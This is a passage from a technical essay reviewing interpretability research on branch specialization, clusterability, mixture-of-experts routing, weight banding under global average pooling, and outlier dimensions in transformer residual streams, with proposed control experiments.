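The probability of $10^{-23}$ shows that the features were not placed in branches independently at random, but it is a poor measure of how strongly they cluster. A branched network gave us little reason to expect independent placement, because neurons in a branch read from the same preceding neurons. Once a branch can detect one kind of curve, it already has most of the parts for others. If the 30 features had been placed in branches as three families instead of independently, the probability of finding all three families in this branch would be 0.2³, or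 0.8 percent.

### The larger kernels of the 5×5 branch

The 5×5 branch is separate from its neighbours, and its kernels are also larger than their 3×3 and 1×1 kernels. A curve takes up more space than a short edge, so curve detectors may work better with large kernels. They might then be concentrated among the neurons with large kernels even if every neuron in the block could exchange information with every other.

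Voss and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They reply that mixed3a and mixed3b are adjacent, operate at the same scale and contain fairly similar features. If kernel size alone mattered, they ask, why does the 5×5 branch of mixed3a have no curve detectors, and the 5×5 branch of mixed3b no colour detectors?

This is a good argument against kernel size as the only cause, because kernels of the same size go with different features in the two blocks. It is a much weaker argument against kernel size as one of several causes. Large kernels might suit both curves and colour contrasts, while the features available from the previous block determine which of them is most common in the branch. Retraining InceptionV1 with equal kernels in all four branches would settle the question, but Voss and colleagues don't report doing this.

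AlexNet is a better counterexample to the objection. Each of its two branches runs on its own processor and has 48 first-layer kernels of 11 by 11 positions, so the branches differ only in their starting weights, but they still specialize.

A small experiment in *What Matters in Branch Specialization?*, a 2021 workshop submission, separates the two factors. The networks had two branches and received images of striped patches. In the first version, one branch was convolutional and the other fully connected, and the network had to output the angle of the stripes and the average colour. The experimenters then ablated each branch by setting its output to zero. Across ten runs, the average error on the angle task was 0.0074 for both the intact network and the convolutional branch alone. It was 0.337 for the fully connected branch alone, the same as with both branches removed. The fully connected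 branch always handled the colour task.

The second version had two identical convolutional branches, and the network had to report the angle and size of the stripes. The branches still specialized in all five runs, though less completely. On the angle task, the average error was 0.05 with one branch alone and 0.27 with the other, compared with 0.008 for the intact network and 0.34 with neither. In these networks, a difference between the branches determined which branch handled which task, but identical branches also specialized. The networks were tiny and the tasks artificial, so the results show that branches can specialize in this way but don't establish what caused the pattern in InceptionV1.

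### Searching unbranched layers for the same division

Branched and unbranched networks learn many of the same features. In both, the first layer usually contains Gabor filters and colour filters. Voss and colleagues therefore suspected that an unbranched network already has two groups of neurons, with strong connections within each group and weak ones between them, and that in a branched network each group forms in one branch.

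They looked for these groups in the weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches. The first step is to arrange the weights in a matrix, with a row for each neuron in the first layer and a column for each neuron in the second. Taking absolute values discards the difference between exciting and inhibiting connections and leaves only their strength. A singular value decomposition then writes the matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

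$$|W| = s_1 u_1 v_1^\top + s_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots, \qquad s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

The vector $u_1$ has one number for each first-layer neuron, $v_1$ has one for each second-layer neuron, and $s_1$ measures how much of the matrix the first pattern accounts for. Neurons with similar entries in the leading vectors tend to connect to the same neurons in the other layer.

Take two edge filters and two colour filters in the first layer, followed by two neurons of each kind in the second. Let connections within a kind have strength 3 and connections between kinds have strength 1:

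$$|W| = \begin{pmatrix}3&3&1&1\\3&3&1&1\\1&1&3&3\\1&1&3&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The decomposition has two patterns. The first, with $s_1 = 8$, has the same entry for every neuron and contributes the average strength of 2 to every connection. The second, with $s_2 = 4$, gives edge neurons and colour neurons opposite signs, so it adds 1 to connections between neurons of the same kind and subtracts 1 from the others.

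Voss and colleagues report that the first factor in InceptionV1 separates colour from black-and-white. The second appears to be frequency, meaning how fine a detail a filter responds to. They found the same two factors in a copy of the network trained on Places.

In a matrix without negative entries, the first factor has no entries of opposite sign, so it usually reflects overall strength, and a division between groups appears in the second factor. Subtracting the average before the decomposition removes the strength pattern and makes the division the leading factor. The article calls its method a singular value decomposition, but its list of contributions calls it "weight PCA", and principal component analysis normally includes this subtraction. If the average was not subtracted, the first factor could separate colour from black-and-white only by the size of its entries, which might just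 mean that one group has stronger connections overall.

Every matrix has a first factor, even a random one, and the article doesn't report how much larger this one is than the rest. The evidence is that the factor matches a distinction people had already seen in AlexNet. This supports the claim that colour filters and edge filters tend to connect to different neurons, but not that they form two cleanly separated subnetworks.

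The evidence also covers only the first two layers. Voss and colleagues did not decompose an unbranched counterpart of mixed3b to see whether curve detectors form a group there, so the evidence doesn't show that every division between branches would form without them. A network with no branches would also be a cleaner comparison than InceptionV1, where nine branched blocks follow the layers they examined. Training adjusts all layers together, so the later branches could have influenced the earlier connections.

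Voss and colleagues reasoned from the second factor that if frequency is the next-largest division, a first layer with more than two branches should also divide by frequency. To test this, they trained a small ImageNet classifier with four branches in its first layer and a design otherwise roughly like InceptionV1's. One branch contained high-frequency black-and-white filters, another mid-frequency, mostly black-and-white filters, a third mid-frequency colour filters and the last low-frequency colour filters.

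This is better evidence than another sorted plot, because the result could easily have been different. But it comes from a single model, and Voss and colleagues judged the branches by eye. The result also has another explanation. Colour and frequency are probably the two most obvious ways first-layer filters differ, so any process that gathers similar filters would produce these four groups, even one that started only once the network had branches.

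### Comparing trained weights with shuffled ones

The decomposition lacks a comparison with chance. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, provide one for a related question, namely whether neurons form groups with strong internal and weak external connections. They treat a network as a graph whose nodes are neurons, or channels in a convolutional network. The edge between two nodes in adjacent layers has a weight equal to the absolute strength of the connection. An algorithm divides the nodes into $k$ groups $X_1, \dots, X_k$, and the quality of the division is

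$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here $W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)$ is the total weight of the edges that leave group $i$, and $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ is the total weight of all edges at each neuron in the group, summed over its neurons. A lower value means the groups are more separate. In the example with strengths 3 and 1, dividing the eight neurons into edge and colour neurons gives 8/32 + 8/32, or 0.5. If every connection had strength 2, the same division would give 1.

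Any layer with a few strong weights and many weak ones will have a fairly low n-cut, because some division will avoid cutting the strong weights. Filan and colleagues therefore randomly shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps their values but destroys their arrangement. They divided each network and its shuffled copies into 12 groups in the same way and compared the n-cuts.

The results depend heavily on the network. Small fully connected networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, were often more clusterable (had a lower n-cut) than all 50 of their shuffled copies. Results for small convolutional networks were mixed. A version of VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, was usually no more clusterable than its shuffled copies unless training included both dropout and pruning (deleting the weakest weights).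 But all six large ImageNet classifiers tested were reliably more clusterable than 99 out of 100 shuffled copies.

Two of these six, VGG-16 and VGG-19, have no branches, so they are fairly strong evidence that training an unbranched classifier on photographs can produce groups of connected neurons. Inception-V3, a successor of InceptionV1, had a particularly low n-cut, which Filan and colleagues attribute to its modular architecture. A low n-cut in a branched network partly reflects the architecture, because connections that the designer left out can't cross between groups.

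Shuffling also removes differences between neurons in their total connection strength, so part of the gap may come from those differences instead of from groups. N-cut doesn't measure what the neurons detect, so it cannot show whether any of VGG-16's groups corresponds to colour or curves.

Pruning changes which neurons are connected, so shuffled copies of a pruned network can either preserve that pattern of connections or scramble it. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) reports an additional control that preserves it by shuffling only the remaining non-zero weights. These copies were more clusterable than fully shuffled ones, so the pattern of connections left by pruning contributed to clusterability. The trained networks were more clusterable still, so the strengths of those connections also contributed.

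To test whether the groups reflect separate computations, Filan and colleagues trained networks on images of two handwritten digits side by side. In one dataset both digits were the same, and the network had to name that digit. In the other the digits were unrelated, and the network had to output the last digit of their sum. Processing the halves separately before combining the results helps with the second task. Networks trained on it were more clusterable relative to their shuffled copies than networks trained on the first task, though not in absolute terms. When the two images occupied separate input channels of a convolutional network, the unrelated pairs produced somewhat more clusterable networks by both measures. The effect is modest, but it connects grouping to the computation the task requires, which comparison with shuffled copies alone cannot do.

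### How training drives branches apart

Voss and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop could explain how branches sharpen a division that may be only weak in unbranched networks. Suppose that one of AlexNet's processors starts with slightly more useful colour filters in its first layer. The second-layer kernels on that processor can then reduce the error more easily by detecting colour combinations, which makes better first-layer colour filters more valuable there than on the other processor. The small initial imbalance grows until each branch has its own speciality. Voss and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't test it.

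Brokman and Gilboa (2022), in *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, study a simpler arrangement in which the mathematics is manageable. Identical branches run from the input to the output, and the network adds their results:

$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{M} v_k(x)$$

If $\theta_k$ stands for the weights of branch $k$, the gradient for that branch is a product of two factors:

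$$\nabla_{\theta_k} L = \left(\frac{\partial v_k}{\partial \theta_k}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial f}$$

The first factor measures how strongly branch $k$ responds to a change in its own weights on this example. The second depends on the error of the whole network and is the same for every branch.

Suppose the correct output is 1 and two branches produce a total of 0.2. The shared factor in their gradients pushes both to increase their output. If the first branch is a hundred times as sensitive on this example, gradient descent changes it a hundred times as fast. The total soon reaches 1, the shared factor drops to zero, and the second branch stops learning from the example before it has contributed much. The second branch might be more sensitive on a different example. Because the branches have the same design, only their random starting weights determine which one learns which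 example.

In their smallest tests, Brokman and Gilboa used branches with a single neuron each. They tried various numbers of branches from 2 to 30 and ran the training 1,000 times for each number. With 10 or more branches, almost every run solved the task. The number of active branches stayed nearly constant as they added more branches, and the surplus ones produced almost no output for any input.

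The larger test used 16 small residual networks as branches of one CIFAR-10 classifier. Some branches specialized in particular classes, and others became inactive. Two of the most informative branches divided the animal images unexpectedly, with one most confident about close-ups of heads and the other about whole bodies.

Brokman and Gilboa also examined the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Each entry measures how changing one weight affects the gradient of another. For squared error, the entry for two weights in different branches is the product of how sensitive each branch's output is to its own weight, so it is zero on any example where either branch is insensitive. In the trained CIFAR-10 network, the Hessian for first-layer weights was nearly block-diagonal, so changing the weights in one branch had little effect on the gradients in the others.

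The factorization of the gradient is exact, but the explanation for the final state is partly conjecture. Brokman and Gilboa assume that at the end of training most weights have almost no influence on the output for most examples. Their branches also stay separate until the final sum, while AlexNet's exchange information after two layers. The analysis makes it plausible that branches would come to differ without any prior division, but it doesn't explain why AlexNet's first layer divides by colour.

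The training schedule can weaken the effect. In another experiment from *What Matters in Branch Specialization?*, networks with two identical branches alternated between training on two tasks. When they switched tasks after every pass through the data, each branch specialized completely in one task. When they switched after every ten passes, both branches contributed to both tasks. The architecture and tasks were the same under both schedules, so they cannot fully determine how the branches divide the tasks. But the slower schedule also produced worse networks, with an average error of 0.084 on the angle task instead of 0.0065, so incomplete learning may account for some of the sharing.

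### What separating the filters costs

Retraining without the separation can show whether good performance requires connections between branches. Krizhevsky and colleagues compared AlexNet with a network on one processor that had half as many kernels in most convolutional layers. AlexNet's error was 1.7 percentage points lower when only the most probable label counted. This comparison mainly shows the benefit of a larger network. Measuring the effect of separation on accuracy would require a network with the same number of kernels and no separation.

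In *Deep Roots*, Ioannou, Robertson and colleagues (2017) compared AlexNet with and without branches, which they call filter groups because each group of filters receives only its own share of the input channels. The version with two groups has about 57 percent fewer connection weights than the version without groups, yet its top-5 error was about 1 percent lower. Top-5 error is the share of images for which the correct label isn't among the five most probable.

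They then replaced ordinary convolutions with grouped ones in newer networks and trained the modified networks from scratch. A 1×1 convolution after each grouped layer mixed the groups again.

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy without groups | Accuracy with groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network-in-Network, CIFAR-10 | 67% | 92.1% | 92.2% |
| Network-in-Network, CIFAR-10 | 75% | 92.1% | 91.7% |
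| ResNet-50, ImageNet (top 5) | 40% | 91.6% | 91.5% |
| ResNet-200, ImageNet (top 5) | 48% | 93.8% | 94.0% |

Differences this small may be noise, but they rule out a large drop in performance from removing connections in these designs. Most of the removed connections were unnecessary, as long as the network could adapt to their absence during training and mix the groups' outputs within the next layers.

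Removing the connections between groups of filters may have done little harm because the filters already fell into nearly separate groups. Large networks may also simply have more weights than they need, in which case removing a similar number of connections at random might have done equally little harm. Ioannou and colleagues show that the strong correlations between filters in adjacent layers are scattered in the ungrouped network but form blocks in the grouped ones. They interpret this as the network reorganizing its strong relations into groups, although the wiring itself forces at least some of the block pattern.

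For the same saving in weights, networks with many groups in early layers and fewer in later ones lost less accuracy than networks with the opposite arrangement. Ioannou and colleagues suggest that later layers combine parts into complex objects and therefore need input from more of the preceding filters. If so, the colour division in the first layer may be unusually easy, and we shouldn't assume that later branches follow equally natural boundaries.

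### Experts in language models

Many recent language models contain a newer kind of branch. A mixture-of-experts model replaces a transformer's feed-forward block with many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. In a dense model, the whole feed-forward block processes every token. Experts can specialize because of their weights, as AlexNet's branches did, and because the router sends them different tokens.

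In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared mixture-of-experts and dense models using 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code. They trained simple classifiers to detect each concept from the activations of only a few neurons. One neuron was often nearly enough in an expert, but not in a dense model that uses a similar number of weights per token. One mixture-of-experts model even did better than a dense relative that uses seven times as many weights per token.

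This comparison favours the experts, however. Herbst and colleagues tested every layer of each dense model but every expert in every layer of the mixture-of-experts models, and reported the best result for each concept. The mixture-of-experts models therefore had many more chances to produce a good neuron by luck. Each expert was also tested only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting. Dividing a dense model's neurons and tokens into random "experts" would show how much of the advantage comes from this procedure.

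For each expert, *RouterInterp* (2026) counted the distinct topics covered by the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select that expert. An expert with a single coherent subject would have a count of one. The actual counts were far above one and only slightly below those for randomly assigned topics. By this measure, experts have some thematic coherence, but labelling one "the biology expert" would be badly misleading.

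Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, make an argument similar to Voss and colleagues' claim about branches. A router scores the experts by multiplying a token's internal vector by a matrix, so tokens with similar vectors must receive similar scores. They conclude that specialization comes from how the model arranges its representations and not from the routing architecture. The point about similar scores is sound, and they confirmed it in five trained models. Their conclusion is harder to accept as a claim about the origin of specialization, because the router and the representations develop together during training.

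The best-controlled test is one where researchers know what a sensible division would be. In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) trained small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts. Each model had 32 experts and used four per token, so four experts could serve each language. They measured specialization as the share of an expert's tokens that came from its most common language, averaged over experts. Random routing would give about one eighth.

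For comparison, they built a reference router that sent clearly language-specific tokens, about half of all tokens, to the four experts for that language and let training determine the routing of the rest. It achieved a lower error than any fully learned router they tried. Forcing every token to follow its language gave the worst result, presumably because digits, punctuation and names occur in all eight languages. Dividing tokens by language therefore helped these models, but only for some of the tokens.

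Falke and colleagues then varied how training balances the load among experts. Without some pressure to use all experts, routers tend to send most tokens to a few of them. Applying this pressure within each text pushes German tokens towards all 32 experts, which works against specialization by language. If the load is instead balanced across 64 texts in various languages, each expert can handle one language and still receive an equal share of tokens.

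In 98 configurations, the number of texts over which training balanced the load mattered much more than the balancing method. Balancing over more texts let experts specialize while keeping all of them in use, and models that did both better also had lower error. The finding held in models 35 times as large. When experts show no specialization, the balancing rule may therefore have kept them from learning a useful division of work.

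## Retraining image classifiers with different pooling and rotated images

Ioannou and colleagues retrained networks with fewer connections mainly to see what happened to accuracy. Retraining can also show where a pattern comes from. In counterfactual retraining, researchers change one choice, train a new network, and check whether the pattern still appears. Weight banding is a useful example because Petrov and colleagues tested changes to both the images and the architecture, which support different conclusions.

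### Drawing a kernel in three colours

The evidence for banding consists mostly of pictures, so it depends on the factorization that Petrov and colleagues used to draw each kernel in three colours. Write the kernel's weights as a matrix $A$ with a row for each position in the grid and a column for each input channel. Non-negative matrix factorization approximates it as

$$A \approx SC$$

where $C$ has three rows, $S$ has three columns, and neither contains negative numbers. Each row of $C$ is a fixed mixture of input channels. Each row of $S$ holds three numbers, the amounts of the three mixtures at one position, and these become the red, green and blue of one pixel. Real weights can be negative, which requires some adjustment, but the idea is the same.

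A 3 by 3 kernel with four input channels might have weights (2, 2, 0, 0) at every position in the top row, (1, 1, 1, 1) in the middle row and (0, 0, 2, 2) in the bottom row. Two mixtures of channels, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), are enough to describe these weights. The top row is twice the first mixture, the middle row is the sum of both, and the bottom row is twice the second. If the first mixture is shown in red and the second in blue, the kernel is a red stripe above a purple one above a blue one.

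The factorization can't favour horizontal stripes over vertical ones or over scattered dots, because it has no information about which positions are neighbours. If we reorder the nine rows of $A$, the same reordering of $S$ fits exactly as well. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) also provides an empirical control, with two layers of InceptionV1 drawn in the same way. The kernels in the earlier layer, mixed4d, had varied spatial structure, while those in mixed5b, near the end of the network, had horizontal bands.

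The method can still make neurons look more alike than they are. It discards whatever three mixtures can't capture, and Petrov and colleagues used a heuristic to match colours across neurons, then sorted the neurons by similarity. To avoid these problems, one could compare the variation between row averages with the variation between column averages in each channel's grid of raw weights. For the first channel in the example, the row averages are 2, 1 and 0, and the column averages are all 1. Shuffling the positions within each kernel would show how large a difference to expect by chance.

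In *An Empirical Investigation of Model-to-Model Distribution Shifts in Trained Convolutional Filters*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) collected more than 524 million 3 by 3 grids from 391 public models and analysed single grids without reducing the channels first. When they compared layers by relative depth, the last tenth differed most from the rest. This fits with something unusual happening near the end of the network, but the differences between depths were small compared with those between tasks, and they didn't look for stripes.

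### What the average over 49 positions discards

After global average pooling, the classifier computes its score for class $k$ from the channel means $y_c$. With a 7 by 7 grid, the score is

$$s_k = \sum_c v_{kc}\,y_c = \sum_c \sum_{i,j} \frac{v_{kc}}{49}\,x_c(i,j)$$

Without pooling, a fully connected layer would have a separate weight $u_{kc}(i,j)$ for each position. Global average pooling has the same effect as forcing these 49 weights to be equal. *Network In Network* (2013), which proposed this design for classifiers, describes the loss of position as an advantage because it makes the output more robust to shifts of the image.

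Suppose one channel detects blue and another detects green. In a picture of sky over grass, the blue channel is 7 all along row 3, the green channel is 7 along row 4, and all other values are zero. In a picture of a meadow behind a lake, the two rows are swapped. Both channels have a mean of 1 in both pictures, so a classifier that receives only these means can't tell the pictures apart.

We can add a channel before the pooling. At each position, it adds the blue value directly above to the green value at that position, subtracts 7 and replaces negative results with zero. For sky over grass, this gives 7 all along row 4 and a mean of 1. For the meadow behind the lake, it gives zero everywhere. The order of blue and green survives the pooling because an earlier layer turns it into the strength of a channel. A kernel that does this across its whole width has a blue-sensitive stripe above a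 green-sensitive one, which is the kind of pattern seen in banding.

This channel has the same mean whether the boundary between blue and green is near the top or bottom of the picture, so it encodes only relative position. Absolute position is harder for a convolutional network to encode because the network applies the same weights everywhere, but it can use the edge of the image as a reference point. Most networks surround each grid with zeros, called zero padding, so that kernels can also be centred on border positions. If every value in a grid is 1, a 3 by 3 kernel of ones outputs 9 in the interior, 6 along the edges and 4 in the corners. Later layers can spread this difference inwards.

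*How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) reports that position is much harder to read from the activations of a VGG16 without zero padding than from those of the standard version. In *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), Islam, Kowal and colleagues report that networks without any padding don't encode position.

Information about position can also pass through global average pooling. In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) placed small photographs at one of up to 49 locations on a black background and trained a ResNet-18 to name the location. Although the network ended with global average pooling, it named every location correctly. When they randomly shuffled the channels after pooling, accuracy with 49 locations dropped to 21.4 percent, so the information lay in which channels were active. They could also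 decode location from a ResNet-18 trained only to classify ImageNet photographs, with its weights kept fixed. Ordinary pooled classifiers can therefore retain position information to the end of the network, as the banding hypothesis requires, but this experiment doesn't show that striped kernels carry it.

### Rotating the images

For most of their experiments, Petrov and colleagues used a simplified classifier that they could change one part at a time. It has six groups of convolutions with pooling layers between them. Global average pooling then reduces the last grid to 512 values, and a fully connected layer turns these into 1,001 class scores. After 90 passes through ImageNet, horizontal bands reliably appeared in the last convolutional layer, called 5b, and usually appeared in the two layers before it.

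They then trained the same network on images rotated by 90 degrees, and the bands became vertical. They had planned this as a check for bugs and numerical problems. It is a good check because a bug in how the software stores or processes rows would have produced horizontal bands again.

The result also confirms the symmetry argument's prediction that the direction of the stripes depends on the images. A pattern that arose regardless of the data would not be expected to turn when the images were rotated. Some structure in trained weights does arise that way. *Emergent weight morphologies in deep neural networks* (2025) describes an instability in fully connected networks that turns nearly uniform random weights into complex patterns whatever the training data.

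Like the symmetry argument, however, the rotation experiment doesn't explain why there are stripes at all. Training might produce them anyway, with a slight difference between the vertical and horizontal structure of the images determining their direction. Rotating each training image at random by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees would better test whether the data are responsible for the stripes themselves. Vertical position would then be no more informative than horizontal position, so uniform stripes in one direction would need another explanation.

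It is also unclear whether the direction comes from the photographs or from their preparation. Many training pipelines randomly mirror images left to right, which makes the horizontal order of objects less useful. Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights*, noticed that such mirroring makes a layer's average kernel more symmetric. If a pipeline mirrors the images before rotating them, the mirroring axis rotates with the photographs, and the experiment can't separate the effect of mirroring from that of the photographs.

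### Removing the pooling

In another version of the simplified network, Petrov and colleagues removed global average pooling, so the fully connected layer received all 49 positions of each channel, and the bands disappeared. In a third version, they averaged each row but kept the seven rows separate, which preserves vertical position but discards horizontal position. This removed the bands from layer 5b, but clear bands were visible in 5a, the layer before it.

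| Version of the simplified network | Weights in the final layer | Bands |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 512,512 | Horizontal in 5b |
| Images rotated by 90 degrees | 512,512 | Vertical in 5b |
| Average of each row only | 3,587,584 | None in 5b, clear in 5a |
| No averaging | 25,113,088 | None in 5b |

Petrov and colleagues call the disappearance of the bands without pooling "pretty strong evidence" that aggressive pooling causes them. They also tried several other changes to the simplified network, and the bands persisted in all of them. This makes the result without pooling more informative, because evidently not just any change to the network removes the bands.

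However, removing the pooling does more than give the classifier access to position. It also gives the final layer 49 times as many weights, and the network overfitted, meaning it fitted its training images at the expense of new ones. *Network In Network* recommends global average pooling partly because it has no weights of its own and so can't overfit. The training signal changes too, because the classifier no longer sends the same gradient to all 49 positions of a channel. The bands may have disappeared because the classifier could now read position directly, or because a network that memorizes its training images benefits less from general features of any kind.

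Keeping the pooling and adding the extra weights elsewhere could separate these explanations. A hidden layer of about 16,600 neurons between the 512 channel means and the 1,001 outputs would bring the classifier to roughly 25 million weights without giving it access to position. If the bands remained, the extra weights could not explain why they disappeared when the pooling changed.

Averaging each column instead of each row would be an even closer match. This version would have the same number of weights as the one with row averages, but would discard vertical position and keep horizontal position. The bands should still appear in 5b if they preserve vertical position, but should disappear, as they did with row averages, if additional weights suppress them.

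The result with row averages is awkward for the hypothesis. As expected, the bands disappeared from 5b when the classifier had direct access to vertical position, and this took only 7 times as many weights in the final layer. But Petrov and colleagues were surprised to find bands in 5a, which the hypothesis doesn't obviously explain. The baseline usually has bands in 5a too, so they may just have stayed there. The hypothesis does refer to position lost through "various pooling operations", and the simplified network also pools between its groups of convolutions, so bands in 5a might compensate for those earlier losses. This would reconcile the result with the hypothesis but make the hypothesis harder to refute, because almost every convolutional classifier pools somewhere.

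### VGG19 keeps its bands

Petrov and colleagues repeated the two main changes in InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19, training each from scratch. Rotating the images rotated the bands in all three networks. Removing the last pooling layer eliminated the bands in InceptionV1 and ResNet50, but VGG19's weights looked much the same as before.

VGG19's architecture offers a likely explanation. In the standard model, the last pooling layer keeps the largest value in each 2 by 2 window instead of pooling globally, which leaves a 7 by 7 grid for the fully connected layers. The classifier can therefore distinguish positions with or without this pooling layer, and removing it only makes the grid finer. *Wise-SrNet* (2021) points out that most classifiers adopted global average pooling only after the VGG models.

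That explains why the removal had so little effect, but not why VGG19 has bands at all if its classifier can already use position information from the grid. AlexNet also passes a grid of positions from a max-pooling layer to fully connected layers, yet it has no bands. Global average pooling can't be necessary for banding, because VGG19 has bands without it. AlexNet and VGG19 differ in many ways, including depth, kernel size and AlexNet's separate branches, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

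There is therefore good evidence for the link between pooling and banding in InceptionV1, ResNet50 and the simplified network, subject to the reservation about capacity. The link does not hold for all image classifiers, since one clear exception is already known.

### A cleaner intervention on padding

Alsallakh and colleagues used retraining to study a different large-scale pattern in convolutional networks. They averaged all the kernels in a layer, across every neuron and input channel, and found that this mean kernel is usually symmetric about its centre. In ResNet models it is noticeably lopsided in some layers, mostly those whose kernels move two positions at a time.

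Whether a kernel covers the padding at both ends of a row can depend on the row's length. In a row of six values with a padding zero at each end, a kernel three values wide that moves two positions at a time covers the left zero and values 1 and 2, then values 2 to 4, then values 4 to 6. It never reaches the right zero. With seven values, a fourth step covers values 6 and 7 and the right zero. Standard ImageNet images are 224 pixels wide, an even number, so the kernels in these layers cover padding only at the top and left.

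Alsallakh and colleagues show that training ResNet-50 on images of 225 by 225 pixels reduces the asymmetry. Changing the image size is a much cleaner intervention than removing the pooling, since one extra row and column of pixels add no weights and hardly change the task. They conclude that the asymmetry is an artifact because it disappears when the padding is even.

Like Petrov and colleagues in their work on banding, Alsallakh and colleagues changed the architecture or the image size and saw a pattern disappear. Yet Petrov and colleagues infer that their pattern is part of an algorithm, while Alsallakh and colleagues infer that theirs is an artifact. The disappearance alone can't support both conclusions. Alsallakh and colleagues also describe the lopsided weights as the way a network adapts to uneven padding, so the weights may well be useful in a network with such padding.

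Their better argument is based on performance. They retrained an image segmentation network, which assigns a category to every pixel, with a kind of padding that avoids the problem. Its accuracy hardly changed, from 60.5 to 60.7 percent on a standard measure of overlap with the correct regions. The network's predictions for an image and its mirror image agreed on 93.6 percent of pixels, up from 91.4 percent. A network can evidently work without the lopsided kernels, and even slightly better. Banding has no comparable result because the simplified network without bands overfitted, so its accuracy would be weak evidence of whether the bands had been useful.

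The mean kernel doesn't help detect bands, because stripes can cancel in the average even when every kernel has them. In the earlier example with red and blue stripes, averaging the four channels gives 1 at all nine positions, which is perfectly symmetric.

### Testing whether the classifier uses the stripes

Petrov and colleagues write that the rotation experiment shows banding to be a product of the dataset that encodes useful information. The experiment supports the claim that banding is a product of the dataset, but not that it encodes useful information, because a feature of the weights can depend on the training images without affecting the network's output. Removing the pooling doesn't establish that the banding is useful either, since it shows what a differently built network learns and not what the original one uses.

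The closest evidence on whether networks use position comes from Islam and colleagues, although it concerns horizontal position. They mirrored street scenes from left to right and ranked the 2,048 channels of a trained segmentation network by how much each channel's average changed. Setting the 500 most sensitive channels to zero reduced accuracy from 74.0 to 64.7 percent, while removing 500 random channels reduced it only to 70.5 percent. This suggests that the network relies on channels that carry position. However, segmentation requires position, and naming the object in a photograph may not. Channels with large activations also tend to change more when the image changes, so the ranking may partly reflect activation size rather than sensitivity to position.

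In another experiment, Islam and colleagues trained classifiers to produce similar channel averages for two different crops of the same image, which discourages them from encoding absolute position. On CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed at 72.6 percent, while the share of images that kept their label after a shift of up to 8 pixels rose from 70.1 to 85.6 percent. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 69.7 to 70.1 percent. Classifiers apparently need little information about absolute position. This isn't evidence against banding, though, because horizontal stripes are suited to detecting relative vertical order, and shifting an image leaves the sky above the grass.

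No test of banding seems to have been published after 2021. Alsallakh et al. and Gavrikov & Keuper cite *Weight Banding* but study other properties of the weights.

The bands' function could be tested directly, without retraining. The test would use a trained network with bands and reverse the order of the rows in every grid that enters the last convolutional layer. A separate test would reverse the columns instead. Both changes move the same number of values and preserve the mean of every incoming channel. If the classifier uses the vertical arrangement that the bands detect, reversing the rows should reduce its accuracy much more than reversing the columns.

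A related test would change the weights instead of the activations, by replacing the rows of each kernel in the last layer with their average. In the example with red and blue stripes, every position would then have the weights (1, 1, 1, 1). The kernel would give each channel the same total weight as before but would no longer respond differently to the top and bottom of its input. A random change of the same size would be a fairer control than averaging the columns, because the columns of a striped kernel are already nearly identical and averaging them would barely change the weights.

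If accuracy fell in these tests, the stripes would have a function in that network, but another network might do equally well without them. To find out, researchers could retrain with position supplied separately, for example through an added channel that contains each position's row number. If the stripes weakened and accuracy stayed the same, that would suggest the stripes had been a substitute for this information. If the stripes persisted, the result would be harder to interpret, because a row number gives only absolute position and a network might still need kernels that detect whether one feature is above another.

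Retraining with larger images would change how much information pooling discards without adding weights. *Wise-SrNet* gives the example of a 16 by 16 grid, where global average pooling averages 256 values per channel instead of 49. If banding compensates for this loss, it should become stronger or spread to more layers as the grid grows. Objects would also cover more positions in a larger image, so the experiment would need a control that keeps the photographs at their original size and fills the extra space with a plain border.

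## Rotating the residual stream and changing the normalization

Removing the pooling from an image classifier also gave its final layer far more weights, which made the result hard to interpret. A transformer's residual stream allows an experiment that is easier to interpret. Inserting a fixed rotation wherever a layer reads from or writes to the stream adds no adjustable weights and doesn't change which functions the network can learn.

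In March 2023, Elhage and colleagues used such rotations to investigate why outliers line up with single coordinates. They considered the parts of a transformer and its training that might treat the axes of the stream differently from other directions, and tested these one at a time to eliminate possible causes. Much of the later work starts from this study, including an experiment that Caples and Neuhaus describe in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*.

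Their model has 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates in its residual stream. They ran 128 texts of 1,024 tokens each through it and counted the coordinates whose absolute value ever exceeded 6. A typical layer had between 20 and 60.

A coordinate counts as an outlier dimension if even one of its values across 131,072 tokens is above 6. This threshold also means something different in models whose activations are larger or smaller overall, which is why *The case for 4-bit precision* (2022) calls it unreliable. Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) found in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* that it was too high to identify outlier dimensions in their own models.

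Elhage and colleagues therefore relied mainly on kurtosis, which should be about 3 without a privileged basis. It was far higher in their model, but fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the activations, as the symmetry argument predicts.

### A normalization without preferred axes

LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause because its mean subtraction and per-coordinate factors depend on the axes. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that scales the whole vector by a single learned factor.

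The new model performed as well as the original, and its tails were about as heavy or slightly heavier. Outliers therefore don't require the parts of LayerNorm that depend on the axes.

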